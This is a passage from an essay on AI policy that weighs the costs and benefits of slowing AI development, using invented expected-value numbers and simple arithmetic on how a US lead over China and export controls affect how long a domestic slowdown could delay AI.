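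Companies with selfish motives could still coordinate. DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes for CFCs, and this made the Montreal Protocol easier to achieve. Similarly, if safety rules bring Anthropic customers and recruits, it has a selfish reason to keep those rules. But if the cynical reading is right, companies will support rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Limiting the speed of AI development equally for everyone would hurt the leading company most, so the best test of sincerity would be whether the company in the lead at the time supports such a limit.

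Some people think a slowdown would be a mistake even if everyone joined it. Amodei himself expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, more people will die of curable diseases with every year of delay. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a disaster 0, the chance of disaster is 10%, and a year's delay reduces the value of the good outcome to 98. Going ahead is then worth 90 on average.

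| Chance of disaster after a year's delay | Average value of delaying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88.2 |
| 9% | 89.2 |
| 8% | 90.2 |
| 5% | 93.1 |

With these invented numbers, the delay has to prevent nearly a fifth of the danger to be worthwhile. Whether it would depends on what people do with the extra time, which was Amodei's old question. He changed his mind because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal about how to build AI safely from current models, unlike those of 2023. Somebody who expects little from another year of alignment research, or who thinks the danger is already small, can reasonably disagree. That person doesn't share an interest in slowing down, so the lack of an agreement with them isn't a failure of coordination.

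The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, takes nearly the opposite view, that pacing within the United States is not enough without an international deal. A simple calculation supports this view by showing that if Chinese developers don't slow down, American developers can't delay AI by more than the length of their lead. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, while the Chinese continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so the world reaches that level of AI nine months later than it otherwise would have. If they cut their speed by three quarters, the lead is gone after a year, and the delay is again nine months.

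A domestic slowdown could give Amodei the extra year or two he hopes for if the American lead were that long, or if something else held China back. In the same example, export controls that kept Chinese developers at three quarters of full speed would make the lead last three years and double the delay to 18 months. This is a good reason for him to want pacing and chip controls together. But the Americans would have no lead left by the end, and he wants to slow down without losing it.

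The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. It is too optimistic if the controls push China into building a strong chip industry. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but he noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as China tried to develop its own chips.
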